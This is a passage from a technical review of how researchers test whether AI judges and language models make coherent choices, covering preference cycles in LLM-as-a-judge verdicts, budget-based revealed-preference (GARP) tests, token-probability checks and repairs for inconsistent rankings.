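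A judge that picks at random passes all the stochastic conditions for pairs, since every probability is ½, so a pass alone is no evidence of a preference. Raising the temperature also makes passing easier, because the log-odds between tokens are divided by the temperature before sampling, which moves every choice towards 50%. For example, suppose a model picks A over B, B over C and C over A, each 70% of the time. Raising the temperature from 1 to 1.25 lowers each figure to 66%, and the cycle then passes the mixture test. In *Benchmarking Large Language Model Rationality Using Measurement Axioms*, Song, Jennings and Davis-Stober (2026) saw more passes at higher temperatures and attributed them to this effect, not to greater coherence.

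With sampled answers, the tester also needs a statistical method for testing conditions stated as inequalities. Song, Jennings and Davis-Stober (2025), in *Benchmarking the Rationality of AI Decision Making Using the Transitivity Axiom*, used order-constrained Bayesian model selection. This method first gives equal weight to every combination of pairwise probabilities, then updates the weights using the answers. The Bayes factor for a condition is the share of the weight that satisfies it after the update, divided by the share that satisfied it before. They count a factor above 3.16 as substantial evidence for the condition, one below 0.316 as substantial evidence against it, and anything in between as inconclusive.

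For five options, only 12% of the possible combinations satisfy the weak version and 5% fit a mixture of rankings. A factor of 3.16 for the weak version can therefore mean that only 38% of the final weight satisfies it. The factor measures how much the answers changed the odds, so a tester who wants to know how probable the condition now is should also report this share.

A bootstrap null tests the narrower question of whether one set of scores plus noise could explain the violations. Chawla and colleagues first measured how far P(A over C) fell short of the strong version, on average, across all triples. They then fitted a curve that predicts each pairwise probability from the gap between the two options' average win rates and never falls as the gap grows. They used this curve to simulate 1,000 data sets, each with as many comparisons as the real one. If almost none of the simulated data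 sets has an average shortfall as large as the real one, noise around one set of scores is unlikely to explain the violations.

The average win rate only approximates the score, however. Win rates bunch together near 0 and 1, so two pairs with the same gap in scores can have different gaps in win rates. With enough data, the test may therefore reject a model that has a single set of scores. Even a correct rejection has several possible explanations, including unequal noise, a mixture of rankings and cyclic preferences. The triangle inequalities can rule out the first two, but only if the cycle is strong enough to violate them.

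## Cycles in the verdicts of AI judges

Developers train many reward models on the verdicts of AI judges, so several groups have measured how often those verdicts fail to fit any ranking. The rates below describe the judges, not the reward models trained on their verdicts.

### A leaderboard that assumes transitivity

AlpacaEval is a leaderboard that ranks language models by how often an AI judge prefers their responses to those of one fixed baseline model. If A beats the baseline more often than B does, the leaderboard places A above B without comparing the two directly. Xu, Ruis and colleagues tested this shortcut in *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025). They had GPT-4-Turbo compare every pair of 20 models on the benchmark's 805 instructions, for a total of about 153,000 pairs of responses. The judge saw each pair in both orders, twice per order, and the researchers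 averaged its probabilities.

Their hard measure treats an average between 0.475 and 0.525 as a tie. The judge fails on an instruction if its verdicts on three models' responses fit no ranking, even one with ties. The table shows how often this happened for four sets of three models, with GPT-3.5-Turbo as a second judge:

| Models compared | GPT-4-Turbo | GPT-3.5-Turbo | GPT-4-Turbo, no tie band | GPT-3.5-Turbo, no tie band |
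|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear gaps between all three | 4.0% | 21.4% | 0.2% | 1.1% |
| First well ahead, other two close | 6.0% | 22.5% | 1.2% | 0.2% |
| First two close, third well behind | 4.0% | 22.9% | 1.0% | 1.9% |
| All three close | 8.5% | 20.9% | 2.9% | 2.0% |

GPT-4-Turbo failed about twice as often when all three models were close as when they were far apart. Removing the tie band cuts every failure rate by about two-thirds or more, so most failures depend on it. GPT-3.5-Turbo often chose by position, so many of its values were near 0.5 after averaging the two orders.

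The soft measure uses the Bradley–Terry formula to predict each preference from the other two, then averages the distances between predicted and observed preferences. For example, if A beats B 73% of the time and B beats C 73% of the time, the formula predicts that A will beat C 88% of the time. GPT-4-Turbo scored 0.11 to 0.14 and GPT-3.5-Turbo about 0.26, where 0 is a perfect fit. But this measure tests whether preferences fit the Bradley–Terry formula, which is a stricter condition than transitivity. In one of the paper's examples, GPT-4-Turbo's responses won 50% of the time against GPT-4o's, and GPT-4o's won 68% against Claude 3 Opus's. The formula predicts that GPT-4-Turbo would win 68% against Claude 3 Opus, and it won 72%. Xu and colleagues call this a subtle violation of transitivity, but the three figures satisfy even strong stochastic transitivity.

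Position bias accounts for nearly all the hard failures among the three close models. On 217 instructions, swapping the order left each of GPT-4-Turbo's three preferences on the same side of 0.5, and the judge failed on only one of these instructions. It failed on 67 of the other 588. The researchers conclude that position bias isn't the only cause and suspect that the judge's criteria sometimes work like rock-paper-scissors. For these three models, a single failure among the 217 instructions is weak evidence for that.

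Asking the judge to reason in writing first made its verdicts less dependent on order but raised the failures from 68 to 153. Part of the rise may come from the averaging. A judge that reasons first usually gives its answer a probability near 1, so if the answer changes with the order, the average is near 0.5 and counts as a tie. Averaging can't explain the whole rise, because failures without the tie band also rose, from 23 to 47.

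The choice of baseline changed the leaderboard. When the researchers used each of the 20 models as the baseline in turn, only 20% of models kept the same rank in all 20 lists, and any two lists agreed on 61% of ranks on average. The models' overall win rates contained no cycle, so rankings can shift with the baseline even without a cycle at that level. Comparing every pair of models and fitting Bradley–Terry scores removes the need for a baseline. It also raised the Kendall correlation with Chatbot Arena, a ranking based on people's votes, from 0.63 to 0.68, or from 0.82 to 0.86 after a correction for length.

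### Sets of four and five responses

In *TrustJudge*, Wang, Song and colleagues (2025) tested larger sets of responses to questions from two benchmarks, MT-Bench and ArenaHard. They used 43,200 pairwise comparisons for sets of four and 50,400 for sets of five. The judge saw each pair in both orders, and they counted a verdict as a tie if it changed with the order. A set failed the test if any three of its responses failed it.

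The researchers also had the judges score single responses from 1 to 5, and checked 10,800 pairs for conflicts between the scores and the pairwise verdicts:

| Judge | Sets of four that failed | Sets of five that failed | Pairs with a conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 32.4% | 54.7% | 36.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 20.3% | 37.0% | 29.7% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 7.2% | 15.2% | 23.3% |
| GPT-4o | 11.7% | 24.3% | 28.0% |

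Some of these conflicts come from the coarse scale. If two responses both score 4 and the judge prefers one of them, the pair counts as a conflict, although a small difference in quality could explain both the equal scores and the preference. Still, a developer may get a different ordering by collecting scores from a judge than by collecting comparisons.

*Voting with the Graph* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) defines the cycle incidence rate as the share of prompts for which a judge's verdicts contain at least one cycle, where ties don't contribute to cycles. On RewardBench 2, a benchmark with four responses per prompt and so six pairs to compare, the rate was between 5% and 9% for current judges, including 5.0% for GPT-5.2 and 8.2% for DeepSeek-V3.2.

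Jahan, Iqbal and Ray Choudhury (2026), in *LFQA-HP-1M*, tested judges on questions that need answers of several sentences. They asked each judge three times at temperature 0 and took the majority verdict. The violation rate was 4.7% for GPT-4o, 12.2% for Llama-4-Scout and 15.3% for Gemini 2.5 Flash. They don't report how many triples of answers these rates are based on.

### Why the rates cannot be compared

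GPT-4o has a failure rate of 24.3% in one of these studies and 4.7% in another. Much of that gap could come from how the researchers counted.

The size of the set being checked is the most obvious influence on how often cycles appear. Gupta and Kumar (2026), in *Diagnosing LLM Judge Reliability*, had four judges compare eight summaries of each of 30 documents on four criteria, with three repeats, for 40,320 calls. When Llama-3.1-70B judged coherence, the same verdicts produced a cycle in 0.8% of triples but at least one cycle in 33% of documents. A judge that tossed a coin for each pair would produce a cycle in 25% of triples, as calculated earlier, but in 62.5% of sets of four and 88% of sets of five.

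Researchers also treat ties differently. If A is slightly better than B and B is slightly better than C, a judge may notice only the larger gap between A and C. It then calls A and B a tie, and B and C a tie, but prefers A to C. Xu and colleagues count this as a failure, as do Wang and colleagues, who found that most of their failures involved ties. Liu and colleagues don't count it as a cycle. *ELSPR* (Yu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) would count all three responses as non-transitive. It counts every response in a group if chains of wins and ties lead from each response to every other, unless the whole group ties. By that measure, 68% of the responses that Qwen2.5-Max judged were non-transitive, which doesn't mean that 68% of its triples were cycles.

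A judge can lower its cycle rate by declaring more ties. Liu and colleagues tried several prompts on Qwen3-32B. The most cautious prompt cut the cycle incidence rate from 6.7% to 2.3%, but accuracy fell from 85.7% to 76.8%.

Jahan and colleagues use a different denominator. They count a triple only if the first two verdicts form a chain, such as A over B and B over C, because otherwise the third verdict can't complete a cycle. A judge that chose at random would have a cycle rate of 50% on this measure. If the labels A, B and C are arbitrary, the filter keeps every cycle but only a third of transitive triples. GPT-4o's 4.7% then corresponds to about 1.6% of all triples, and Gemini's 15.3% to about 5.7%.

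When a judge's verdict changes with the order of the answers, recording it as a tie removes false cycles but can create inconsistent ties. Repeating the same prompt and taking the majority verdict does not remove the effect of order.

Finally, some benchmarks contain harder pairs than others. In *Pair Difficulty Matters*, Brocai and Becker (2026) had six AI judges compare texts that people had already rated: 200 school texts for ease of reading and 200 student essays for quality. When the order of the two texts was swapped, GPT-5.4-mini kept its verdict on 96% of the school-text pairs with the furthest-apart ratings but on only 66% of those with the closest. The same judge would therefore fail more often on a benchmark with more close pairs.

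| Study | What the rate is a share of | What counts | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xu and colleagues | Instructions, with three responses each | Cycles and inconsistent ties | 4.0–22.9% |
| Wang and colleagues | Sets of four | Cycles and inconsistent ties | 7.2–32.4% |
| Liu and colleagues | Prompts, with four responses each | Cycles | 5–9% |
| Jahan and colleagues | Triples whose first two verdicts form a chain | Cycles | 4.7–15.3% |
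| Gupta and Kumar, coherence | Triples | Cycles | 0.8–4.1% |
| Brocai and Becker | Triples | Cycles | 0.0% |
| Brocai and Becker | Triples | Inconsistent ties | 3.6–29.3% |

### Three repairs

One repair cleans the verdicts before anyone trains on them. Yu and colleagues wanted to train a small judge, Qwen2.5-7B, on the verdicts of Qwen2.5-Max. Their procedure has four steps:

1. Draw an arrow for each verdict between responses to the same question, with arrows both ways if the verdict changed with the order.
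2. Find the groups in which chains of arrows lead from every response to every other.
3. Within each group, rank the responses by their number of wins, counting a tie as a win for both.
4. Delete every training example that disagrees with the new ranking.

The cleaning kept about 80% of the data. Averaged over the training sets, the share of non-transitive responses fell from 64.3% for judges trained on the raw data to 50.5% for those trained on the cleaned data. Deleting a random 20% made little difference, so the improvement came from which examples were removed, not how many. Agreement with people barely changed, from 66.5% to 67.1%.

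Liu and colleagues instead remove cycles from the verdicts during reinforcement learning. The policy writes several responses to a prompt, and the judge compares every pair. Suppose A beats B and C, B beats C and D, and C beats D, but D beats A. If the reward is wins minus losses, A and B tie at +1, and C and D tie at −1. The program searches for an ordering that contradicts as few verdicts as possible, then deletes the verdicts that contradict it. Here, the ordering A, B, C, D contradicts only D's win over A. Deleting that verdict changes the rewards to +2, +1, −1 and −2, breaking the ties. A quick approximate search is enough for so few responses.

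With this reward, Qwen3-14B scored 52.9% on Arena-Hard, a benchmark of difficult requests, compared with 51.6% with plain win rates. Each figure is an average over five training runs, and the gap is about two standard errors. For Qwen3-8B, trained with a different algorithm, the gain was 0.6 points, or about one standard error. Gupta and Kumar used an exact version of the same idea to rank summaries with four judges. Compared with plain win rates, it brought the ranking closer to people's rankings for one judge, made no difference for two, and moved it further from them for the fourth.

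The third repair uses the judge's probabilities instead of its verdicts. Suppose that when A comes first, the judge gives A a probability of 0.8, a tie 0.05 and B 0.15. When B comes first, it gives A 0.4, a tie 0.1 and B 0.5. The two verdicts disagree, so the usual method records a tie. Wang and colleagues instead add the probabilities across the two orders. The totals are 1.2 for A, 0.15 for a tie and 0.65 for B, so they record a win for A.

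This cut the failure rate in sets of five from 15.2% to 4.4% for Llama-3.1-70B and from 24.3% to 6.0% for GPT-4o. Agreement with human-checked labels rose from 80.4% to 81.6% for Llama-3.1-70B and from 78.7% to 81.5% for GPT-4o. Both improvements are partly due to having fewer ties, which leaves fewer chances for an inconsistent tie. A tie also always counts as wrong when the correct label names a winner, so even breaking those ties at random would make about half of them right.

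To reduce conflicts between scores and verdicts, they had the judge score on a 100-point scale and averaged the possible scores, weighting each by the probability the judge gave it. This lowered the conflict rate for Llama-3.1-70B from 23.3% to 14.9%.

### Random error or several criteria

Whether cycles are mistakes affects what developers should do about them, since some training methods accept cycles instead of removing them. Liu and colleagues treat cycles mainly as random errors around a true ranking, though they concede in an appendix that responses with different strengths can produce real cycles. According to Yu and colleagues, a judge may produce cycles because the differences between responses are too small for it to notice, or because it prefers whichever response wins on two of three criteria, like the earlier judge of accuracy, brevity and tone. *Contextual Relevance and Adaptive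 Sampling for LLM-Based Document Reranking* (2025) favours the second explanation for some search queries, because a document can be relevant in several valid ways.

Failures are concentrated among responses of similar quality. They could come from noise or from conflicting criteria, since both have the most effect when no response is clearly better overall.

Swapping the order is more informative, because a preference that rests on stable criteria should survive the swap. In Brocai and Becker's data, a triple counts as a cycle only if all three verdicts stayed the same after the swap, and the share of triples that formed cycles rounded to 0.0% for every judge. Judging which text is easier to read leaves little room for competing criteria, but cycles were just as rare for essay quality, which has many aspects. Inconsistent ties were common, and judges that changed their verdicts more often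 after a swap tended to have more of them (a correlation of 0.93). Together with the single failure in Xu and colleagues' 217 order-independent cases, this is strong evidence that order effects and near-ties cause most of the measured failures.

Gupta and Kumar's results support the same conclusion. Their judges assessed summaries on one criterion at a time, which should have removed conflicts between criteria, yet cycles still appeared. For Llama-3.1-70B, cycles were most widespread on fluency, where they affected two-thirds of documents and the summaries barely differed.

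However, "random error" is a misleading name for much of this. In the earlier test by Shaik and colleagues, verdicts changed when the order changed but not when the same order was repeated, so sampling the judge again in the same order won't remove these errors.

*Can LLMs Rank?* (Pokharel, Farabi and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence that cycles do not come only from variation between runs. In the study, language models prioritised homeless households for services and emergency patients for treatment. A Llama model produced the fewest cycles within a run, but a Qwen model produced the most similar rankings from one run to the next. If cycles came only from variation between runs, the same model would probably do best on both measures. Some cycles may therefore recur in every run. Stable criteria would produce such cycles, but so would a constant order effect.

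The success of the repairs is only limited evidence of what causes the cycles. In Liu and colleagues' simulations, 85% of the verdicts their method deleted were errors, but the simulations assumed a single true ranking with random mistakes. The human labels that Yu and colleagues used cover only two responses per question, so they can't show whether people's preferences form cycles.

A direct test would collect verdicts on each criterion separately and use them to predict which triples should form cycles when the judge considers overall quality. It would then check whether those cycles appear and whether they persist when the order and wording change. Gupta and Kumar collected verdicts on separate criteria, but not on overall quality.

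## Budget and portfolio tests of language models

AI judges compare two responses at a time, without prices or a budget, so a tester can't directly apply the generalized axiom of revealed preference (GARP) to their verdicts. Economists have run this test on language models by giving them points to spend. They tested policies that answer questions in words, not reward models.

### GPT-3.5 with 100 points to spend

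The first such test was the one that Chen and colleagues ran on GPT-3.5 Turbo. They told the model to act as a human decision maker and choose what it liked most. The two goods differed between four domains:

- risk: two assets, only one of which would pay out
- time: a payment today and a payment in a month
- social: a payment to the model and a payment to a stranger
- food: meat and tomatoes

The prompt gave prices in the form "1 point = X units". For each domain, the researchers ran 25 budgets 100 times. They also recruited 347 people from a representative US sample for the same tasks. The table shows average CCEI scores, where 1 is the best possible:

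| Domain | People | GPT-3.5 | GPT-3.5, prices reworded | GPT-3.5, 11 options |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk | 0.980 | 0.998 | 0.901 | 0.843 |
| Time | 0.985 | 0.997 | 0.884 | 0.908 |
| Social | 0.967 | 0.997 | 0.698 | 0.871 |
| Food | 0.963 | 0.999 | 0.894 | 0.780 |

In the standard version, between 81 and 95 of the 100 runs in each domain contained no GARP violations. Luck can't explain this, because 99.9% of simulated random choosers violated GARP on these budgets. Raising the temperature from 0 to 1 barely changed the scores but increased the share of invalid answers to 9.8%.

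The last two columns show scores after the researchers changed the presentation. In one version, they wrote the prices as "Y points = 1 unit", which left every budget set unchanged. In the other, they listed 11 bundles from the budget line and asked the model to pick one. A coherent chooser can violate GARP slightly when its favourite bundle lies between two listed ones, but this probably explains little of the drop, because people's scores fell by less with the same 11 options. Rewording the prices also lowered people's scores less than GPT-3.5's.

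The researchers also fitted a utility function to the choices in each domain. For GPT-3.5, the fitted function was nearly the same in all four: both goods had a weight close to one half, and the exponent on each quantity was between 0.47 and 0.52. This is roughly

U(a, b) = √a + √b.

People's fitted functions differed much more from one domain to another. Someone who maximises √a + √b divides their points in proportion to the two exchange rates. If one point buys 3 units of the first good or 1 unit of the second, they put 75 of their 100 points on the first. GPT-3.5 could therefore have got its high scores by splitting the points in proportion to the two numbers in the prompt, whether the goods were tomatoes or payments to a stranger. The Bronars check doesn't detect such mechanical rules.

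The same rule can't explain the low scores with reworded prices. Splitting the points in proportion to the new numbers would always buy equal quantities of both goods, which passes GARP because it maximises the smaller quantity. Chen and colleagues suspect that the model fell back on a 50–50 split because the wording was unfamiliar, but always splitting the points equally would pass too. The violations must come from the model switching between rules or applying one erratically. In the social domain, it even tended to buy more of a good when its relative price was higher.

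### Why a human panel is not a fair comparison

GPT-3.5 looks far more coherent than people when compared with the three-good panel that Aguiar and Kashaev used. Only 20 of the 154 people in that panel satisfied GARP over 50 budgets, and the panel's mean CCEI was 0.870.

However, the two tests differ in difficulty. Fifty choices contain 1,225 pairs that could contradict each other, while 25 contain 300, and adding choices can lower the CCEI but never raise it. A third good also makes longer cycles possible and gives people more to keep track of. The prices came from different distributions, which affects how often the budgets cross. The panel comes from a study of how people deal with unknown odds, which may be harder than dividing points between meat and tomatoes.

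Chen and colleagues' own participants are a much better benchmark for GPT-3.5 than the three-good panel because they faced the same tasks as the model. For risk, the gap between GPT-3.5 and the panel is 0.128, while the gap between GPT-3.5 and these participants is only 0.018. Comparing a language model with the panel would require giving it the same 50 three-good budgets.

### Newer models, other formats and personas

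*When Experimental Economics Meets Large Language Models* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2025) repeated the risk and social tasks with four newer models. GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 had average scores between 0.994 and 1.000. Two much smaller models did slightly worse. Llama-3.1-8B scored 0.953 for risk and 0.968 for social choices, and Qwen2.5-7B scored 0.980 and 0.994.

In this standard version, the model answered one budget at a time and could see the earlier conversation. In one variation, the researchers put all 25 budgets into one prompt. In another, they replaced free answers with 21 listed options. Each change lowered the scores of Llama and Qwen but not those of GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3. GPT-3.5's lower scores with listed options may therefore reflect a weakness of less capable models. Wang and colleagues didn't change the wording of the prices, so their study doesn't show whether newer models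 have also overcome that problem.

Both formats also let a model see its earlier answers, so it can copy whatever rule it used before, which makes consistency easier. Asking about each budget in a separate conversation would be a harder test.

The evidence on personas is mixed. Chen and colleagues told GPT-3.5 to act as a young child, an elderly person or someone with only an elementary education, and its scores barely changed. Wang and colleagues tried 14 personas, including occupations, on each of their four models and found no significant effect on any model. But Andrews reports that Wen's *Economic Rationality under Specialization* (2025) found much lower GARP compliance when prompts assigned expert roles such as "biotechnology expert" or "economist".

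A lack of data is unlikely to explain the disagreement. Wang and colleagues ran 100 simulations per condition, and had calculated from GPT-3.5's results that 24 would be enough to detect a difference of 0.01 in the risk task. Persona type isn't an obvious explanation either, since both studies used occupations. Differences in the models, the tasks or the wording of the roles could still explain the disagreement. For now, testers should treat the system prompt as part of what they are testing and report the results for each role separately.

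### Moral questions with a budget

GARP normally assumes that more of a good is better, which doesn't hold for survey answers. If someone's preferred answer on a five-point agreement scale is 2, then 4 is a worse answer for them. *The Moral Mind(s) of Large Language Models* (Seror, 2025) adapted the test to survey answers and applied it to 39 models.

Each model answered five questions on a scale from 0 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). They asked whether it is acceptable to:

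- withhold the truth to spare someone's feelings
- let machines make moral decisions if they are more efficient
- use personal data without consent for the good of society
- risk harm to a few people to save many
- restrict people's autonomy to improve overall welfare

A model first answered five questions freely. In each of the next 160 rounds, it could choose only from a limited set of answer sheets. Every round started from a "corner", a sheet on which each answer is either 0 or 5. Moving an answer one step away from the corner used 1 point for four of the questions and 2 points for the other, and the model had to use its full budget of 12 points.

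Suppose the corner is all 0s and the first question has the higher price. The model can answer 2 to every question, which costs 4 + 8 = 12, or it can answer 0 to the first question and 3 to each of the others, which also costs 12. The test has 160 rounds because there are 32 corners and five questions that can have the higher price.

If the budget was large enough to reach the model's free answer from a corner, Seror used the opposite corner instead. This kept the free answer out of reach, so spending more could always bring the model closer to it. That restores a version of "more is better", so GARP can be applied to the costs in the usual way.

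By direct count, 521 answer sheets cost exactly 12 in every round, but each prompt listed only a random 100 of them to keep the prompt short. The test treats a chosen sheet as preferred to every affordable one, including those the model never saw. Even a perfectly coherent model could therefore fail, and Seror warns against drawing strong conclusions from the raw CCEI scores, which ranged from 0.167 to 0.417.

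Seror instead compared each model with 1,000 simulated choosers that picked at random from the same menus. A model passed at the 5% level if at most 5% of the simulated choosers matched or beat its CCEI. Seven of the 39 models passed, and two of those, Claude 3 Sonnet and a version of Gemini 1.5 Flash, also passed at the 1% level. If all the models had chosen at random, about two would have passed at the 5% level. Some models therefore probably did have a pattern in their answers, but the test can't rule out random choice for most of the 39.

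Passing did not correspond to capability. Llama 3.2 1B, one of the smallest models, passed, while GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B did not. Llama 3.2 1B and GPT-4o had the same CCEI, 0.333, but their results differ because Seror built the random benchmark from each model's own menus. On Llama 3.2 1B's menus, 4.5% of random choosers did at least as well as the model, compared with 30.1% on GPT-4o's. For each of five models, including one version of GPT-4, more than 95% of random choosers did at least as well.

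Seror's estimates of the ideal answers for the seven models that passed were all between 2.2 and 3.1, close to the neutral value of 2.5. Seror reads this as a sign that the models' moral views are similar. But the corners are symmetric around 2.5, so nearly random choices would probably produce similar estimates. Llama 3.2 1B answered 0 to every question when it could answer freely, yet its estimated ideals were between 2.2 and 2.8. A fitted utility function can be far from the model's unconstrained answers, and the fit alone doesn't show which is the better guide to its preferences.

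### Reading preferences from token scores

Buchanan and Foster used pairs of investments instead of budgets. Each investment had an expected return between 2% and 18% and a standard deviation between 10% and 55%, and the model had to reply with a single letter, A or B. For seven open-weight models, they read the model's scores (logits) for the two letters directly. The difference between these scores is the log-odds of choosing A, so one query per pair was enough. For five proprietary models, they mostly had to estimate the odds by sampling answers repeatedly.

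They ran six checks on the twelve models, each scored from 0 to 1:

- **Completeness:** how much probability the model puts on the listed letters.
- **Reflexivity:** whether A and B are equally likely when both describe the same investment.
- **Monotonicity:** whether the model prefers an investment with a higher return and a lower risk.
- **Transitivity:** when the first two comparisons among three investments form a chain, whether the third agrees with it.
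- **Continuity:** whether the model's preference passes through indifference as one investment gradually improves from worse than a second one to better.
- **Independence of irrelevant alternatives:** whether the odds between two investments stay the same when the tester adds a third that is worse than both.

Every model had a perfect score for monotonicity and continuity. Completeness was above 0.9 for all but Llama 3.1 70B, which put about a quarter of its probability on tokens other than A and B. The other three checks gave these results, with a measure of scale explained below:

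| Model | Reflexivity | Transitivity | Independence | Scale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.836 | 0.994 | 0.920 | 0.04 |
| Ministral 3 8B | 0.088 | 0.994 | 0.824 | 0.10 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.269 | 1.000 | 0.763 | 0.16 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.797 | 0.986 | 0.327 | 0.25 |
| Qwen 3 8B | 0.014 | 0.957 | 0.644 | 0.31 |
| Qwen 3 14B | 0.001 | 0.983 | 0.322 | 0.63 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.000 | 0.968 | 0.122 | 1.48 |
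| Claude 4.6 Sonnet | 0.000 | 1.000 | 0.503 | 0.28 |
| GPT-4o | 0.009 | 1.000 | 0.301 | 0.38 |
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 0.072 | 0.857 | 0.498 | 0.39 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.008 | 1.000 | 0.586 | 0.49 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 0.000 | 0.987 | 0.802 | 1.04 |

Transitivity was between 0.957 and 1.000 for eleven models and 0.857 for Claude 4.5 Haiku, while random choice would score 0.5. However, the test was fairly easy because one investment was better on both return and risk in a third of the pairs, and the researchers averaged results across the two orders in which the options were presented before scoring. Two alternative prompt wordings lowered the scores of some open-weight models to about 0.89.

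The order of the options had a large effect. A model that picks A 90% of the time when the two investments are identical scores 0.2 for reflexivity, and most of the models scored lower than that. This failure is harmless when the options are identical, as Buchanan and Foster say, because the investor gets the same portfolio either way. But their appendix shows that order also decides choices between different investments. When the options were swapped, the open-weight models chose the same letter, and so a different investment, in 14% of pairs that traded return against risk. This happened in 42% of pairs designed to be about equally good, and in none where one investment was better on both return and risk.

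The models also scored poorly on independence of irrelevant alternatives. A score of 0.5 means that adding a third option multiplies or divides the odds between the first two by 3. Gemma 4 scored 0.122, which means a factor of about 15. Buchanan and Foster link these failures to order effects because models with one problem often have the other.

The scale of a model's scores may matter more. The last column gives this scale as the change in log-odds when the utility of one investment rises by one unit. Among the seven open-weight models, independence falls steadily as the scale rises, except in Gemma 2. Doubling all the log-odds squares the odds, so the same relative disturbance produces a lower score in a more decisive model. When the researchers trained three copies of one model to have scales of 1, 2 and 4, independence fell from 0.95 to 0.86 to 0.50. The pattern doesn't hold for the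 five proprietary models, but sampling error affects most of their scores.

A low independence score therefore doesn't always mean that the model's choices change. If a model favours one investment by odds of 1,000 to 1 and those odds are divided by 15, it still chooses that investment 98.5% of the time.

### How stable the fitted objective is

Buchanan and Foster next fitted a utility function to each model's choices:

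utility = μ − β(σ² + μ²),

where μ is the expected return and σ the standard deviation, both in percent. A positive β means that the model avoids risk. All twelve models had a positive β, from about 0.003 to 0.011.

For example, one investment might have a 5% return with a standard deviation of 10%, and another an 8% return with a standard deviation of 20%. The formula gives the safer investment a higher utility only if β is above 0.0088. With the original prompt, only Ministral 3 8B (0.0114) and Llama 3.1 8B (0.0091) had a β that high, so the formula predicts that the other ten models would prefer the riskier investment.

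But these estimates depend heavily on the wording. When the researchers presented the same investments in a compact layout, Ministral's β fell to 0.0043 and Llama's to 0.0002, which is close to indifference to risk. Rewording the prompt changed Llama's estimated attitude to risk by more than the range across the twelve models. Llama's transitivity score was 0.994 with the first wording and 1.000 with the second. A model can therefore rank investments almost perfectly consistently under each wording while the two rankings reflect quite different objectives.

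When Buchanan and Foster asked four open-weight models for written reasoning, the estimated effect of order grew in all four. Estimated risk aversion fell in two models and rose in the other two.

### Training a model towards a known utility

In a final experiment, the researchers trained Llama 3.1 8B to follow the utility formula with a β they chose. For each training menu, they calculated the log-odds the formula implied and adjusted the model's weights to bring its log-odds closer to that value. This isn't preference tuning, since the training target came from the formula and nobody compared responses. The experiment is a useful check on the method because the correct answer is known in advance.

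The method recovered the targets well on menus the model had not seen in training. The estimated β was 0.000087 for a target of 0.0001 and 0.00456 for a target of 0.0045.

Models that matched the formula closely were still not coherent in every respect. In a first version of the experiment, the fitted formula explained over 99% of the variation in the models' log-odds, but independence was only 0.36 for the low target and 0.59 for the high one, compared with 0.92 for the untrained model. The researchers then added penalties for order effects and for changes in the odds when a worse option appears, and made some other changes for the low target. Independence rose to 0.95 for the low target and 0.80 for the high one, but transitivity for the high target fell from 0.999 to 0.958, below that of the model they started from.

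This result also matters for preference tuning, because a model trained on a single, perfectly coherent objective can still give answers that violate coherence conditions on menus of a different form.

### The missing comparison

Apart from that experiment, these studies tested language models as their developers had released them, so they can't show whether or how preference tuning changed the coherence of the models' choices. GPT-3.5's tendency to split points in proportion to the exchange rates, for instance, could come from its pretraining text, the example answers it was trained to imitate, or the reward.

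The gap Rawat noted in March 2026 is narrower, because it concerns only policies tuned with methods that drop the Bradley–Terry assumption. Some of these methods treat training as a game between two policies, each trained to produce the response that wins the comparison. Because there are no GARP or SARP tests of the resulting policies, Rawat considers it an open question again whether they satisfy revealed preference conditions. Rawat's survey also advises using these tests to diagnose a trained system, not to show that it has a stable utility function.

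Later work does not appear to have closed either gap. Buchanan and Foster explicitly distinguish their fine-tuning from preference tuning in their July 2026 paper. None of the GARP studies that Andrews reviewed in August 2026 tests a policy trained with the newer methods or compares a language model before and after preference tuning.

Aguiar and Kashaev's work on Chronos-2, a time-series forecasting model, is the closest that review comes to a before-and-after study. They trained the model on 40,000 simulated shoppers whose purchases all satisfied GARP, then had it predict the choices of the 154 people in the three-good panel. Its error fell by 31% for the next choice and by 17% to 18% over longer horizons. But they did not measure whether the model's own predictions satisfied GARP.

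A direct test would give the same budgets to one model before any tuning, after it has learned to imitate good answers, and after preference tuning. Before tuning, the model may not follow instructions well enough to state a valid purchase. The tester could avoid this by labeling the options with letters and reading the probability of each letter, as Buchanan and Foster did. Using both price wordings at each stage would also show whether tuning teaches the model a stable way of valuing the goods or only a rule for one familiar kind of question.

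## Transitivity tests of language models: noise, one ranking or several

Instead of using budget tests, which need prices, several research groups have asked language models to choose between two options many times and checked whether the choices fit a ranking. They tested policies through their stated answers, not reward models. Nearly all found some inconsistent choices, but they disagree about whether the cause is noise around one ranking, a mixture of several rankings, or preferences that no ranking describes.

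### One utility function with noise

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) made the best-known case for a single ranking in *Utility Engineering*. They used 510 short statements about the world, on subjects from receiving $100 to the abolition of the US Electoral College. They gave a model two statements at a time and asked which state of the world it would prefer. They then fitted a Thurstonian model, which treats the utility of each option as a draw from a normal distribution with its own mean μ and standard deviation σ:

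P(A over B) = Φ((μ_A − μ_B) / √(σ_A² + σ_B²)),

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal. The means give the ranking, and the standard deviations account for answers that go against it. Mazeika and colleagues concluded that the models' preferences were transitive and stable over repeated questions, and that they became more coherent as models grew larger and more capable.

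Part of that trend could come from larger models answering more decisively. Random answers often form cycles, so a model that answers less randomly can have fewer of them. The fit also covers only the statements on the list.

### Changing one attribute at a time

Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026) address the second limitation in *Incoherent Values?*. They took statements from the same list and had Claude Opus 4.6 write three better and three worse versions of each by changing one attribute. In one of the resulting seven-step ladders, the middle statement is that a human is happy for ten minutes. The lowest step is a faint flicker of contentment, and the highest is happiness more intense than the person has ever felt. GPT-5.5 checked the ladders, and 100 of 146 passed.

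Each language model then compared every step with 30 fixed statements from other subjects, answering 20 times per pair, ten times in each order. One fixed statement was that an alligator is saved from death. If a model values human happiness, it should choose greater happiness over saving the alligator at least as often as it chooses lesser happiness.

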